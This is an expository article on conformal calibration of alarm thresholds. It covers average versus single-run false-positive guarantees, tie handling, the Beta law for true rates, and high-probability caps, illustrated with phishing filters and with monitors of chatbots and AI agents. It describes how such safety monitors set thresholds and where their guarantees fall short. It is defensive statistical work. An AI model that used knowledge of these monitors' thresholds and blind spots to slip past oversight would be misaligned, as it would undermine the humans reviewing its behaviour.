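# False-positive guarantees for conformally calibrated alarms: on average and for a single run

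## Alarm thresholds and the three false-positive rates

Conformal calibration is a statistical method for setting an alarm's threshold, using the scores a classifier gives to cases known to be harmless. The alarm goes off when a new case scores higher than almost all of them. The method grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others introduced in 1999. Researchers now apply conformal calibration to phishing filters, monitors of language models and robots that may be about to fail a task.

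Conformal calibration is appealing because its guarantee on false alarms needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution and holds for small samples as well as large ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that a conformal guarantee holds even when the scores are random noise, although the output is then useless. Likewise, an alarm built on a worthless classifier would keep its false-alarm rate near the target but catch hardly any attacks.

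The usual guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples an operator might have collected. But an operator collects one sample and deploys one threshold, whose false-positive rate may be lower or higher than the average.

### A monitor with 999 calibration messages

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to catch messages that ask for help with an attack. A classifier reads each message and returns a score between 0 and 1, higher for more suspicious messages. The company picks a threshold, and any message that scores above it raises an alarm and goes to a human reviewer. A message is benign if an alarm on it would be a mistake, and such an alarm is a false positive. The company is willing to send 1% of benign messages to review.

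To find the threshold, it sets aside 999 benign messages as a calibration set. These messages must not be used in training, because a classifier tends to give unusually low scores to benign examples from its training data, and a threshold based on those scores would be too low for new messages. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) builds a calibration layer of this kind for email classifiers. The classifier is trained, validated and frozen, then calibrated on separate legitimate mail before it is deployed. Any later update to the classifier requires a fresh calibration set.

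Once the company has its threshold, 10,000 more benign messages arrive. A false-positive rate of exactly 1% would mean 100 false alarms among them.

That rate is a share of benign messages and is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how common attacks are. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing, with a classifier that catches 90% of the phishing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 500 legitimate emails go to analysts every day, and at 1.5%, about 750 do. The classifier also catches about 450 phishing emails, so even at 1% more than half of the alarms are false. A conformal bound on the false-positive rate does not limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat that share as a separate quantity,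 the false discovery rate, and control it with an additional procedure.

### The alarm rule and the conformal p-value

The company sorts its 999 calibration scores from highest to lowest and takes the tenth as its threshold. In general, with n calibration cases and a target rate α, the operator computes

K = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down, and the alarm goes off when a new score strictly exceeds the K-th largest calibration score. In the example, 0.01 × 1,000 gives K = 10.

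Many papers state the same rule through a conformal p-value. For a new message with score s, this is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

and the alarm goes off when p ≤ α. Suppose that three of the 999 calibration messages score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 4/1,000 = 0.004 and the alarm goes off. With nine such messages p is 0.010 and it still goes off, and with ten p is 0.011 and it stays silent. Having at most nine calibration scores at or above s is the same condition as s lying strictly above the tenth largest, so the two forms always agree. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, use this pair of rules for a quite different purpose, to test whether a language model has memorised a passage. Their benign cases are comparable passages that were absent from the training data, and their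 alarm is a claim of memorisation.

The p-value is only a rank, and Bista and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that an email is phishing. They use it to run several thresholds from one calibration set. An email with p above 0.10 passes without review, one at 0.005 or below is blocked automatically, and analysts and specialists handle the range between.

Cooper and colleagues define the certified false-positive rate as the largest multiple of 1/(n + 1) that does not exceed the target rate. For the company, 1/(n + 1) is 0.1%. With fewer than 99 calibration messages, a 1% target gives K = 0, and the alarm can never go off.

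Alarming only when a score is strictly above the threshold matters when scores tie. Language models that return a probability on request tend to return round numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 11 distinct scores on Bista and colleagues' corpus of 39,935 emails. If many benign messages share the threshold score, the strict rule flags none of them, while a rule that alarmed on equality would flag them all. Ties can therefore only lower the false-positive rate, but they can also cause missed attacks. With GPT-4o, which returned ten distinct scores, the strict rule at a 1% target flagged 0.1% of legitimate test emails but caught only 56.4% of the phishing and spam. An ordinary threshold tuned on validation data caught 88.7% of the phishing and spam and flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails.

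Rounding in the software can undo the strictness. *PrefixGuard* (2026) monitors the trajectories of AI agents for signs of failure. An early version of its code compared scores at too low a precision, which erased the tiny step between the threshold and the calibration scores tied with it, and the false-alarm rate rose in several experiments.

### Independent and exchangeable messages

A calibration set is informative only if new benign messages resemble the old ones. Two common assumptions make this precise. Messages are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about any other. They are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

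I.i.d. messages are always exchangeable, but exchangeable messages need not be independent. Suppose the company shuffles an archive of 10,999 benign messages, calibrates on the first 999 and replays the other 10,000 through the monitor. The shuffle makes every order equally likely, so the messages are exchangeable. They are not independent, because if the highest-scoring message in the archive is in the calibration set, it cannot also be among the 10,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) lists such sampling without replacement among the standard sources of exchangeability.

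The average guarantee needs only exchangeability. A guarantee about one particular threshold needs more, because the quantiles of the calibration scores must converge to those of the underlying distribution as the number of scores grows, and the quantiles of exchangeable scores may not. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume i.i.d. data when they turn to single calibration sets. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes the same assumption for certified thresholds in monitors of AI agents.

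### The certified, true and realised rates

"False-positive rate" can mean three different numbers. The table lists each with a value from the running example. The true rate of 1.2% and the count of 131 false alarms are invented.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example | Can the operator observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified rate | The false-positive rate named in the guarantee | 1% | Yes, before deployment |
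| True rate | The probability that the deployed threshold flags a new benign case | 1.2% | No |
| Realised rate | False alarms divided by benign cases in a finite stretch of use or testing | 131 of 10,000, or 1.31% | Only with labels |

The certified rate depends only on n and K, so the company can calculate it before looking at any scores. The true rate depends on the threshold this calibration set produced, and another 999 messages would have given another threshold and another true rate. Bates and colleagues imagine a company that acquires one expensive set of clean data and builds an outlier detector on it. That company can learn very little from the average guarantee about how its own detector will perform, because the average is over many companies with different data. Even with 1,600 calibration cases and a 1% target, they note, a true rate above 1.5% remains quite possible. Across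 calibration sets, the true rate follows a known distribution, the Beta law.

The company also cannot determine the true rate from its calibration scores. Nine of the 999 scores (0.9%) lie above the threshold because of how the threshold was chosen. Barring ties, exactly nine would lie above it whether the calibration set was lucky or unlucky.

The true rate is what the company would measure on an endless supply of i.i.d. benign messages. The realised rate on a finite set scatters around it, and the scatter tends to shrink as the set grows. At a true rate of 1.2%, 10,000 messages produce 120 false alarms on average, and any count from about 100 to 140 would be unremarkable. *PrefixGuard* treats its 10% false-alarm budget as a calibration target that finite test sets can exceed, and one configuration reached 11.2%. Gao found a much wider gap on a benchmark of agent tasks, where thresholds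 meant for 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. One cannot tell from a realised rate alone how much of such an excess comes from chance in the test, an unlucky threshold or a change in the cases.

Calculating the realised rate also requires someone to decide which cases were benign. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) call the true rate a threshold's "false alarm risk" and the realised rate on test sequences the "false alarm rate". They list the lack of safety labels during deployment as an inherent difficulty of monitoring. Reviewers who check every alarm can count the false ones, but the denominator also includes unreviewed benign messages that raised no alarm. When attacks are rare, the total number of messages approximates the denominator well. With 100 attacks mixed in among the 10,000 benign messages, dividing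 by 10,100 would change the rate from 1.31% to 1.30%.

### What a per-run cap might limit

A run consists of one calibration set, the threshold computed from it, and the deployment that uses that threshold. An operator who asks for at most 1% false positives "in this run" wants more than the average guarantee provides, and the request is ambiguous.

A guarantee may concern the true false-positive rate of the threshold computed from one particular calibration set. Without assumptions about the scores, no threshold computed from a finite sample is certain to meet such a guarantee, because any calibration set might be unrepresentative. An operator can instead have a high-probability guarantee, which Schirmer and colleagues define as a bound that holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses the example of δ = 0.1, where at least 90% of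 calibration draws yield corrected p-values that are valid for the particular set drawn.

A review team with fixed working hours probably cares more about a count, such as the number of false alarms among the next 10,000 benign messages. A cap on the true rate does not determine that count. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a little under half of all batches of that size would contain more than 100 false alarms. The beta-binomial distribution describes the count when both the calibration set and the messages are random.

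The operator might instead mean the frequency along a stream, which is the number of false alarms so far divided by the number of benign messages so far. One false alarm in the first fifty benign messages already makes this frequency 2%, so a limit on it must be looser early on or apply only in the long run. Methods that control this frequency typically adjust the threshold as labels arrive, so the threshold has no single true rate.

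Work on AI agents often uses "run" for one execution of a task, which we call an "episode" here. An episode is one conversation or one agent trajectory, and it may include many chances to alarm. Several monitors treat a whole episode as one case. Schirmer and colleagues count one false alarm if any step of a safe output sequence crosses the threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) ranks the highest score of a new robot episode against the highest scores of successful calibration episodes.

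### Two averages behind the word "marginal"

The average guarantee, which statisticians call marginal, averages over both calibration sets and the kinds of input that may arrive. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a failure that each kind of averaging allows. An unusual batch of calibration data can spoil nearly all later predictions, and a method can err too often in one subgroup and too rarely in another while its overall error rate is correct.

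Suppose that 80% of the company's benign messages are in English and that its threshold flags 0.5% of them, while it flags 3% of benign messages in other languages. The true rate is then 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. The company has met its target, but someone who writes in Portuguese is six times as likely to face a false alarm as someone who writes in English. A larger calibration set would make the true rate more likely to be close to 1%, but it would leave the gap between languages where it is.

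Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a starker example. A predictor with a 5% error rate errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and he notes that both groups could object to the 5% figure. He calls validity "training conditional" if it holds for the particular data used and "object conditional" if it holds for the particular input. Any false-positive guarantee already has a third kind of validity, "label conditional", because it covers only benign cases.

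A cap on the true rate therefore does not protect the worst-off group, as Gao points out for monitors of AI agents. An operator who wants that protection can give each group its own threshold, as Vovk does by comparing a new case only with calibration cases of the same category. Each threshold is then based on fewer calibration cases. If 200 of the company's 999 calibration messages were in languages other than English, the threshold for that group would be the second largest of 200 scores. Several of the task suites in Gao's study had too few cases to calibrate and test a separate threshold.

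## The average guarantee and the spread it leaves

The company with 999 calibration messages sets its threshold at the tenth-highest score. By the marginal guarantee, this rule flags 1% of benign messages on average, which a short counting argument proves. If the messages are also i.i.d., similar reasoning gives the full distribution of the true false-positive rate across calibration sets. The company can use that distribution to work out how far its own threshold's rate may be from the average.

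### The proof by ranks

Imagine sorting the 999 calibration messages and one new benign message by score, highest first. If the messages are exchangeable, and assuming for now that no two scores are equal, the new message is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions. The alarm goes off when the new message's score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most nine calibration messages score higher, which puts the new message in the top ten. The probability of that is 10/1,000, or 1%.

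With n calibration cases there are n + 1 positions, and the same count gives

P(false alarm) = K / (n + 1)

Because K is α(n + 1) rounded down, this probability never exceeds α.

The argument depends only on the order of the scores. A worse classifier would sort the messages differently, but the new message would still be equally likely to land in any position, provided the company finalised the classifier before scoring the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues present the result as a special case of the permutation test, which Pitman formalised in 1937.

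A common mistake is to leave the new message out of the n + 1. Suppose an operator with 100 calibration messages sets the threshold at the second-highest score, expecting a 1% false-positive rate because only one of the 100 exceeds it. A new benign message scores above that threshold with probability 2/101, or 1.98%. With 1,000 messages, the same mistake gives 11/1,001, or 1.10%, so it matters most when calibration data are scarce.

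### Attainable rates and tied scores

With n calibration cases, the average false-positive rate can only be a multiple of 1/(n + 1), so an alarm with a target rate of α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases to go off at all. The minimum is 9 cases for a 10% target, 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

Between these points, the average rate can fall well below the target. With 198 calibration messages and a 1% target, K is still 1 and the average rate is 1/199, or 0.50%. One more message raises K to 2 and the average rate to exactly 1%. The shortfall generally shrinks as n grows. With 2,000 messages, K is 20 and the average rate is 20/2,001, or 0.9995%.

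Ties can lower the rate further. If coin flips break every tie before the n + 1 cases are sorted, the new case is again equally likely to take any position, so it lands among the top K with probability K/(n + 1). The strict rule alarms only if fewer than K calibration scores equal or exceed the new one, and then the new case is among the top K however the coins fall. The strict rule therefore alarms with probability at most K/(n + 1), and less often when a block of tied scores straddles the threshold.

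When scores are coarse, these blocks determine the available false-positive rates far more than n does. Bista and colleagues varied the target for GPT-4o, which returned only 10 distinct scores. Every target they tried from 0.1% to 1% led to the same decisions, which flagged 0.1% of legitimate test emails. The rate was 1.5% at a 5% target and 6.7% at a 10% target. Claude Sonnet 4, with 11 distinct scores, flagged 0.8% at both the 1% and 5% targets.

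An operator can recover the missing alarms by breaking ties at random. If G calibration scores lie above the new score and E are equal to it, the randomised p-value is

p = (G + U(E + 1)) / (n + 1)

where U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Vovk calls predictors of this kind "smoothed", and their average error rate equals α exactly. When Bista and colleagues tried the randomised rule on GPT-4o's scores at a 1% target, it caught 80.0% of the phishing and spam, up from 56.4%, and flagged 1.1% of legitimate test emails. But 17.2% of the test decisions depended on the random number, and two runs with different random seeds disagreed on 7.0% of emails. An analyst could see an email blocked that would have passed a minute later, so they kept the deterministic rule.

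Finer scores help without that drawback. Bista and colleagues also let GPT-4o answer with some randomness and scored each email three times. Single answers gave 33 distinct scores across the emails, and averages of three gave 105. At the 1% target, the share of phishing and spam caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. Averaging takes two more model calls per email, and the operator has to decide on it before calibration.

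### Label-conditional prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal prediction in its usual form returns a set of possible labels for a case, and it makes an error when the set omits the true label. The basic version compares each case with the whole calibration set, regardless of label, so its error rate is an average over all labels. Vovk tested it on the 4,601 labelled messages in Spambase, using 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. With a 5% target, the error rate averaged 3.35% for legitimate email and 7.74% for spam over 100 random splits.

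The label-conditional version compares a case only with calibration cases that have the label being tested. In the same experiment, its error rates averaged 4.97% for email and 4.82% for spam. The alarm rule is one half of this method. It tests only the label "benign", against benign calibration cases, and raises an alarm when the p-value is α or less. Vovk proved in 2012 that the average error rate within each label stays at or below the target. He later described a spam filter that uses only the email half and bounds the probability of mistaking email for spam. Calibrating this filter requires no examples of spam, and a company that has never recorded an attack can likewise calibrate an alarm.

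Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors published in 2024, extends the rule from yes-or-no errors to costs of varying size. Suppose the company's reviewers read only the flagged messages in each conversation. The cost of a threshold for one benign conversation could be the share of its messages that they must read, a number between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the threshold rises. The company then chooses the lowest threshold at which

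(total cost over the n calibration conversations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the new conversation, whose cost is unknown but cannot exceed 1.

If the company knew the new conversation's cost, it could choose the lowest threshold at which the average cost over all n + 1 conversations is at most α. That threshold would not depend on the order of the conversations, so by exchangeability the new one's expected cost would also be at most α. The actual threshold is at least as high, because the company assumed the highest possible cost for the new conversation. A higher threshold cannot raise the cost, so the guarantee holds for the actual threshold too.

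If the loss is 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence, the condition in conformal risk control with n = 999 and α = 1% allows at most nine calibration scores above the threshold. The lowest such threshold is the tenth-highest score, so it gives the same rule as the conformal alarm. Its guarantee also holds on average over calibration sets.

### Three email classifiers at a 1% target

Bista and colleagues compared this rule with three common ways of setting a threshold, using three classifiers. They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on 26,202 emails, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. They set the conformal thresholds using 2,000 legitimate emails, and the other thresholds using a validation set that included 1,705 legitimate emails. The test set held 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

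The simplest alternative was a threshold on the raw scores, chosen on the validation set. Temperature scaling first rescales the scores with a single fitted number, and isotonic regression first passes them through a fitted non-decreasing step function. Each table cell gives the share of legitimate emails flagged, then recall (the share of phishing and spam caught).

| Classifier | Raw threshold | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Conformal |
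|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.8% / 99.6% | 1.3% / 99.7% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 4.0% / 93.8% | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% / 88.7% | 1.5% / 88.7% | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

The three alternatives gave identical results for Claude and GPT-4o. Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can reverse the order of two scores or separate emails with the same score. With 10 or 11 distinct scores, each method put the threshold between the same two neighbouring values. The methods differed slightly for BERT, which produced 1,176 distinct scores.

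Claude's 4.0% false-positive rate is too far from the target to be explained by chance in the validation set. A threshold that truly flags 4% of legitimate emails would flag about 68 of 1,705, while a threshold tuned to 1% should have flagged no more than 17. More likely, the validation methods raised alarms on emails tied at the threshold. If so, using a strict inequality on the same validation emails would have removed much of the excess, and the result of the comparison depends more on how ties are treated than on the conformal guarantee.

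The conformal rule kept the false-positive rate below 1% for all three classifiers, but the average guarantee does not ensure this for any one threshold. All three results also came from the same calibration and test emails, so they are not independent trials. Those two sets of emails were drawn from the same mix of sources. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one archive of legitimate email and tested it on another, it flagged 2.1% of the test emails.

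### What an average of 1% leaves open

False-positive rates can vary almost arbitrarily between deployments and still have the same average. Vovk gives an extreme example, a randomised predictor whose score is 0 for every case. All the scores tie, so the randomised p-value equals U, the tie-breaking number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose an operator draws U once and keeps it for the whole deployment. There is a 99% chance that U exceeds 0.01 and the alarm never goes off, and a 1% chance that it goes off on every message, including all benign traffic. The false-positive rate averaged over operators is still exactly 1%.

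Even without deliberate randomness, the average guarantee alone cannot rule out runs that almost always err. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, recomputes the scores with the new case included and sets no calibration data aside. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score function for which full conformal prediction, run at target α, errs on virtually every future case for close to a fraction α of data sets. They describe the function as highly degenerate, and ordinary ones may behave well.

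The company's alarm rule avoids these extremes because it uses a classifier fixed in advance and does not break ties at random. If the benign messages are also i.i.d., the distribution of the true false-positive rate follows from the ranks.

### Deriving the Beta law

A calibration message's tail share is the share of all benign messages that would score higher than it does. A message with the median benign score has a tail share of 50%, and one at the 99th percentile has a tail share of 1%.

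A message's tail share is the fraction of the benign score distribution that lies above its score. When scores are continuous, a random benign message has probability x of landing in the top fraction x of that distribution. The tail shares of the n calibration messages are therefore independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The higher a message's score, the smaller its tail share.

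The true rate of the deployed threshold is the probability that a new benign message scores above the K-th largest calibration score. By definition this is that calibration message's tail share, so the true rate is the K-th smallest of n uniform draws. For it to lie close to x, one draw must fall at x, K − 1 draws below it and n − K above it. Counting the ways to assign the draws gives the density

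f(x) = n! / ((K − 1)! (n − K)!) × x^(K − 1) × (1 − x)^(n − K)

Statisticians call this distribution Beta(K, n − K + 1). Its mean and variance are

mean = K / (n + 1)

variance = K(n − K + 1) / ((n + 1)² (n + 2))

The n tail shares divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The true rate is the combined length of the first K gaps, so its mean is K/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank proof.

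The chance that the true rate exceeds some level E has a convenient form, which Vovk derived. The threshold is too low for level E exactly when fewer than K calibration messages come from the top E of the benign distribution. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so

P(true rate > E) = P(Binomial(n, E) ≤ K − 1)

About ten of the company's 999 calibration messages should come from the highest-scoring 1% of benign messages. If nine or fewer do, the tenth-highest calibration score lies outside that top 1%, so the true false-positive rate is above 1%.

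Bates and colleagues state the Beta law for conformal p-values in outlier detection and credit it to Vovk. They treat low scores as suspicious, but the distribution is the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ties can only help here too, because with tied scores the chance of exceeding any given level is no greater than the Beta law gives.

The mathematics is much older than conformal prediction. In 1941 Samuel Wilks published a paper on the sample size needed to set tolerance limits, which are limits computed from a sample and meant to contain a given share of the population. His limits were order statistics, such as the smallest and largest values observed. Tukey and others extended the theory in the 1940s, including to distributions with ties. Vovk shows that his own result follows from their work if one applies Wilks's limits to the calibration scores. The alarm threshold is then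 a one-sided tolerance limit for the scores of benign cases.

Fraser's 1957 textbook, which Vovk cites, also distinguished the two kinds of guarantee. It separates tolerance regions that contain a given share of the population on average from those that contain that share with a given probability.

### The spread with 99, 999 and 9,999 messages

For the company, n = 999 and K = 10, and the true rate follows Beta(10, 990), which has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The table compares the company's calibration set with sets a tenth and ten times its size. All three have a 1% target and an average rate of exactly 1%.

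| Calibration messages | K | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | 95th percentile of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 points | 37% | 2.98% |
| 999 | 10 | 0.31 points | 46% | 1.57% |
| 9,999 | 100 | 0.10 points | 49% | 1.17% |

A larger calibration set makes true rates far above 1% much rarer, even though the chance of exceeding 1% rises and approaches one half. With 99 calibration messages, the distribution of true rates is skewed, so most thresholds have a rate below the mean (the median is 0.70%) and a minority have rates far above it. The skew decreases as the calibration set grows. Among thresholds whose true rate exceeds 1%, the average true rate is 1.99% with 99 calibration messages and 1.27% with 999.

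According to the binomial formula, about 24% of calibration sets the size of the company's give a true false-positive rate above 1.2%, the value assumed in the running example. About 7% give a rate above 1.5%, and about 0.5% a rate above 2%. At the 95th percentile, reviewers would receive about 157 false alarms per 10,000 benign messages instead of the 100 they had planned for.

Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα). Since nα is close to K, an operator can estimate the relative spread as 1/√K, which is about 32% for K = 10 and 10% for K = 100. To keep the same relative spread, a stricter target needs a proportionally larger calibration set. For example, 9,999 messages at a 0.1% target give K = 10, as do 999 messages at a 1% target. With 1,600 calibration points and a 1% target, the probability that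 the true rate exceeds 1.5% is about 3%, a case Bates and colleagues call "quite possible".

Vovk ran an experiment with almost the same numbers as the company's. He drew 1,000 handwritten digits for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing from a collection of 9,298, and repeated this 100 times. The target error rate was 1%, where an error was a prediction set that left out the true digit. The error rate averaged 1.06% with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, and the four trials he lists individually ranged from 1.2% to 2.2%. In theory, the threshold and the finite test set each contribute a standard deviation of 0.31 points, and the square root of the sum of their squares gives a total of 0.44.

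Bista and colleagues measured the spread for BERT by drawing smaller calibration sets from their 2,000 legitimate emails. The table compares their standard deviations with those the Beta law gives for fresh calibration sets of the same size.

| Calibration emails | Standard deviation across subsamples | Standard deviation under the Beta law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 points | 0.98 points |
| 500 | 0.3 points | 0.44 points |
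| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 0.31 points |
| 2,000 | 0.0 points | 0.22 points |

The subsamples understate the spread because they all come from one pool. Only one set of 2,000 emails can be drawn from a pool of 2,000, so the zero in the last row gives no information about how another 2,000 emails would have behaved. Smaller subsamples overlap, which also reduces the spread. For samples of n from a pool of N, the variance of the threshold's rank within the pool is (N − n)/(N + 1) times the Beta law's. When each subsample is half the pool, the standard deviation is about 29% too low.

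The subsamples also share any chance variation in the pool they were drawn from. The average false-positive rate was 0.6% at every size, although fresh calibration sets would average about 1% if ties were rare. The pool's highest scores were probably a little high compared with those of the test emails, and this affected every subsample.

The same problem affects Bista and colleagues' estimate of how much work the conformal threshold saves. At 2% phishing, they calculate that BERT produces 58 false positives per 10,000 emails with the conformal threshold and 83 with the raw threshold, a saving of 25 (95% interval 10 to 43). They obtained the interval by resampling test emails with the calibration set fixed. Under the Beta law, the count would vary between sets of 2,000 calibration emails with a standard deviation of about 22 per 10,000, so a new set could shrink the saving to almost nothing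 or double it.

### Claims about many monitors and about one

Suppose 1,000 companies each collect their own 999 i.i.d. benign messages and apply the alarm rule at a 1% target. Their true rates will average very close to 1%, or less if scores tie. About 459 of the companies will have a true rate above 1%, about 69 will be above 1.5% and about 5 above 2%. A regulator overseeing all of them can rely on the average, and so can a company that recalibrates every month on fresh messages, since the average of twelve independent true rates has a standard deviation of only 0.09 percentage points.

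The average converges in this way only if the calibration sets are independent. If a vendor sells one threshold to 1,000 customers, they all depend on the same calibration set, and a threshold that is too low will be too low for all of them. The average guarantee also requires the operator to keep the threshold that the rule produces. An operator who collects two calibration sets and deploys the lower threshold to try to catch more attacks has an average false-positive rate of nearly 1.2%.

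A company with one monitor can say that its procedure flags at most 1% of benign messages on average over calibration sets and new messages. This requires only exchangeability. If the messages are i.i.d., it can add that 95% of calibration sets of this size give a threshold with a true false-positive rate below 1.57%. It cannot say that its own threshold flags at most 1% of benign messages, because with continuous scores, 46% of these calibration sets give a threshold that flags more.

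The average guarantee also does not extend to a test that pools many messages. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of two new messages have a correlation of 1/(n + 2) because they are computed from the same calibration set. For the company, that correlation is only about 0.001, but its effect adds up over a large batch. They study Fisher's combination test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, and both numbers large, a test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of benign batches does so on 20.5% of them on average. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is 71.7% or more.

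To guarantee with 95% confidence that its own threshold has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the company would have to choose a smaller K. This would raise the threshold, so the alarm might miss more attacks.

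## Capping the true rate of the deployed threshold

To cap the false-positive rate of its own threshold, the company has to choose two numbers, the cap α and a failure probability δ. A high-probability guarantee then holds if, for i.i.d. benign messages with any score distribution,

P(true rate > α) ≤ δ

The probability is over the calibration sets that the company might have collected. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of those sets would give it a threshold that flags at most 1% of benign messages. Some papers call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to α.

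### Lowering K from 10 to 5

The company can get this guarantee from the same alarm rule by choosing a smaller K. From the Beta law, the chance that the K-th largest of n calibration scores has a true rate above α is a binomial probability, so the company takes the largest K for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ K − 1) ≤ δ

The table gives this probability for 999 calibration messages and a cap of 1%.

| K | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
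|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 22.0% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 13.0% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For δ = 5%, K is 5. The threshold moves from the tenth-highest calibration score to the fifth-highest, which halves the average false-positive rate. Because K must be a whole number, the chance of failure is 2.9%, below the 5% that the company was willing to accept. For δ = 1%, the company would need K = 3, because K = 4 gives a 1.01% chance of failure.

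A higher threshold also misses more attacks, and how many more depends on the classifier. Suppose benign and attack scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that flags 1% of benign messages then catches 37% of attacks, while one that flags 0.5% catches 28%.

More calibration data reduces this cost. The next table keeps the 1% cap and δ = 5%.

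| Calibration messages | K for an average of 1% | K for the cap | Average rate under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | none | no alarm possible |
| 299 | 3 | 1 | 0.33% |
| 999 | 10 | 5 | 0.50% |
| 2,999 | 30 | 21 | 0.70% |
| 9,999 | 100 | 84 | 0.84% |

Except in the smallest samples, the cap lowers K by about 1.64√(nα), where 1.64 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. As n increases, this reduction grows more slowly than K, so the average rate rises towards 1%. With 9,999 messages, the classifier in the example above would catch about 35% of attacks.

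### The minimum number of calibration messages

The most cautious choice is K = 1, an alarm only for messages that score above every calibration message. Even this breaks the cap if none of the n calibration messages comes from the highest-scoring fraction α of benign messages. Each message misses that fraction with probability 1 − α, so all n miss it with probability (1 − α)^n. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

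n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Rate | Minimum for an average | Minimum for a cap, δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At δ = 5% the minimum is roughly 3/α, about three times what the average guarantee requires. Going from δ = 5% to δ = 1% raises the minimum by only about half, whereas a cap ten times stricter needs about ten times as many messages.

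Tong, Feng and Li (2016) derive the same formula in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They swap the results of two examples, giving 45 cases for a 10% cap with δ = 5% and 29 for a 5% cap with δ = 10%.

The minimum cap matters most when the class to protect is rare. Tong and colleagues also study forecasts of state-led mass killing, where they want to cap the rate of missed onsets. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations are onsets, and their method reserves half of the onsets for setting the threshold. With 30 onsets and δ = 10%, the cap cannot be below 7.4%. They suggest 20% as a reasonable cap for this problem.

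### Three published routes to the cap

Tong and colleagues work on Neyman-Pearson classification, which tries to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below a cap. Their umbrella algorithm randomly splits the labelled benign examples in half, trains a classifier on one half together with all the attack examples, scores the other half and picks the threshold by the binomial rule above. They count ranks from the lowest score, so the company's K = 5 would be their k = 995. The algorithm works with any classifier that returns a score, including logistic regression and random forests.

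They also simulated choosing the threshold without the correction. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each from the two normal distributions in the example above, with half the cases benign on average. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the benign cases in the sample. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept the true rate below 5% for at least 95% of the data sets.

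An operator can repeat the random split several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. In simulations, this kept the false-positive rate under control and lowered the rate of missed attacks, but Tong and colleagues' proof covers only a single split.

Stephen Bates, Anastasios Angelopoulos and three co-authors published upper-confidence-bound risk control in 2021. The method works with candidate thresholds instead of ranks. For each candidate, the operator counts the false alarms in the calibration set and computes an upper confidence bound on the true rate. The operator then deploys the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α.

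Searching through many thresholds this way needs no extra correction, because raising a threshold can never add false alarms. The search breaks the cap only if it ends at or below the highest threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds α. In that case, this highest threshold had no more calibration false alarms than the chosen one, so its bound was also at most α. The bound was then below the threshold's true rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

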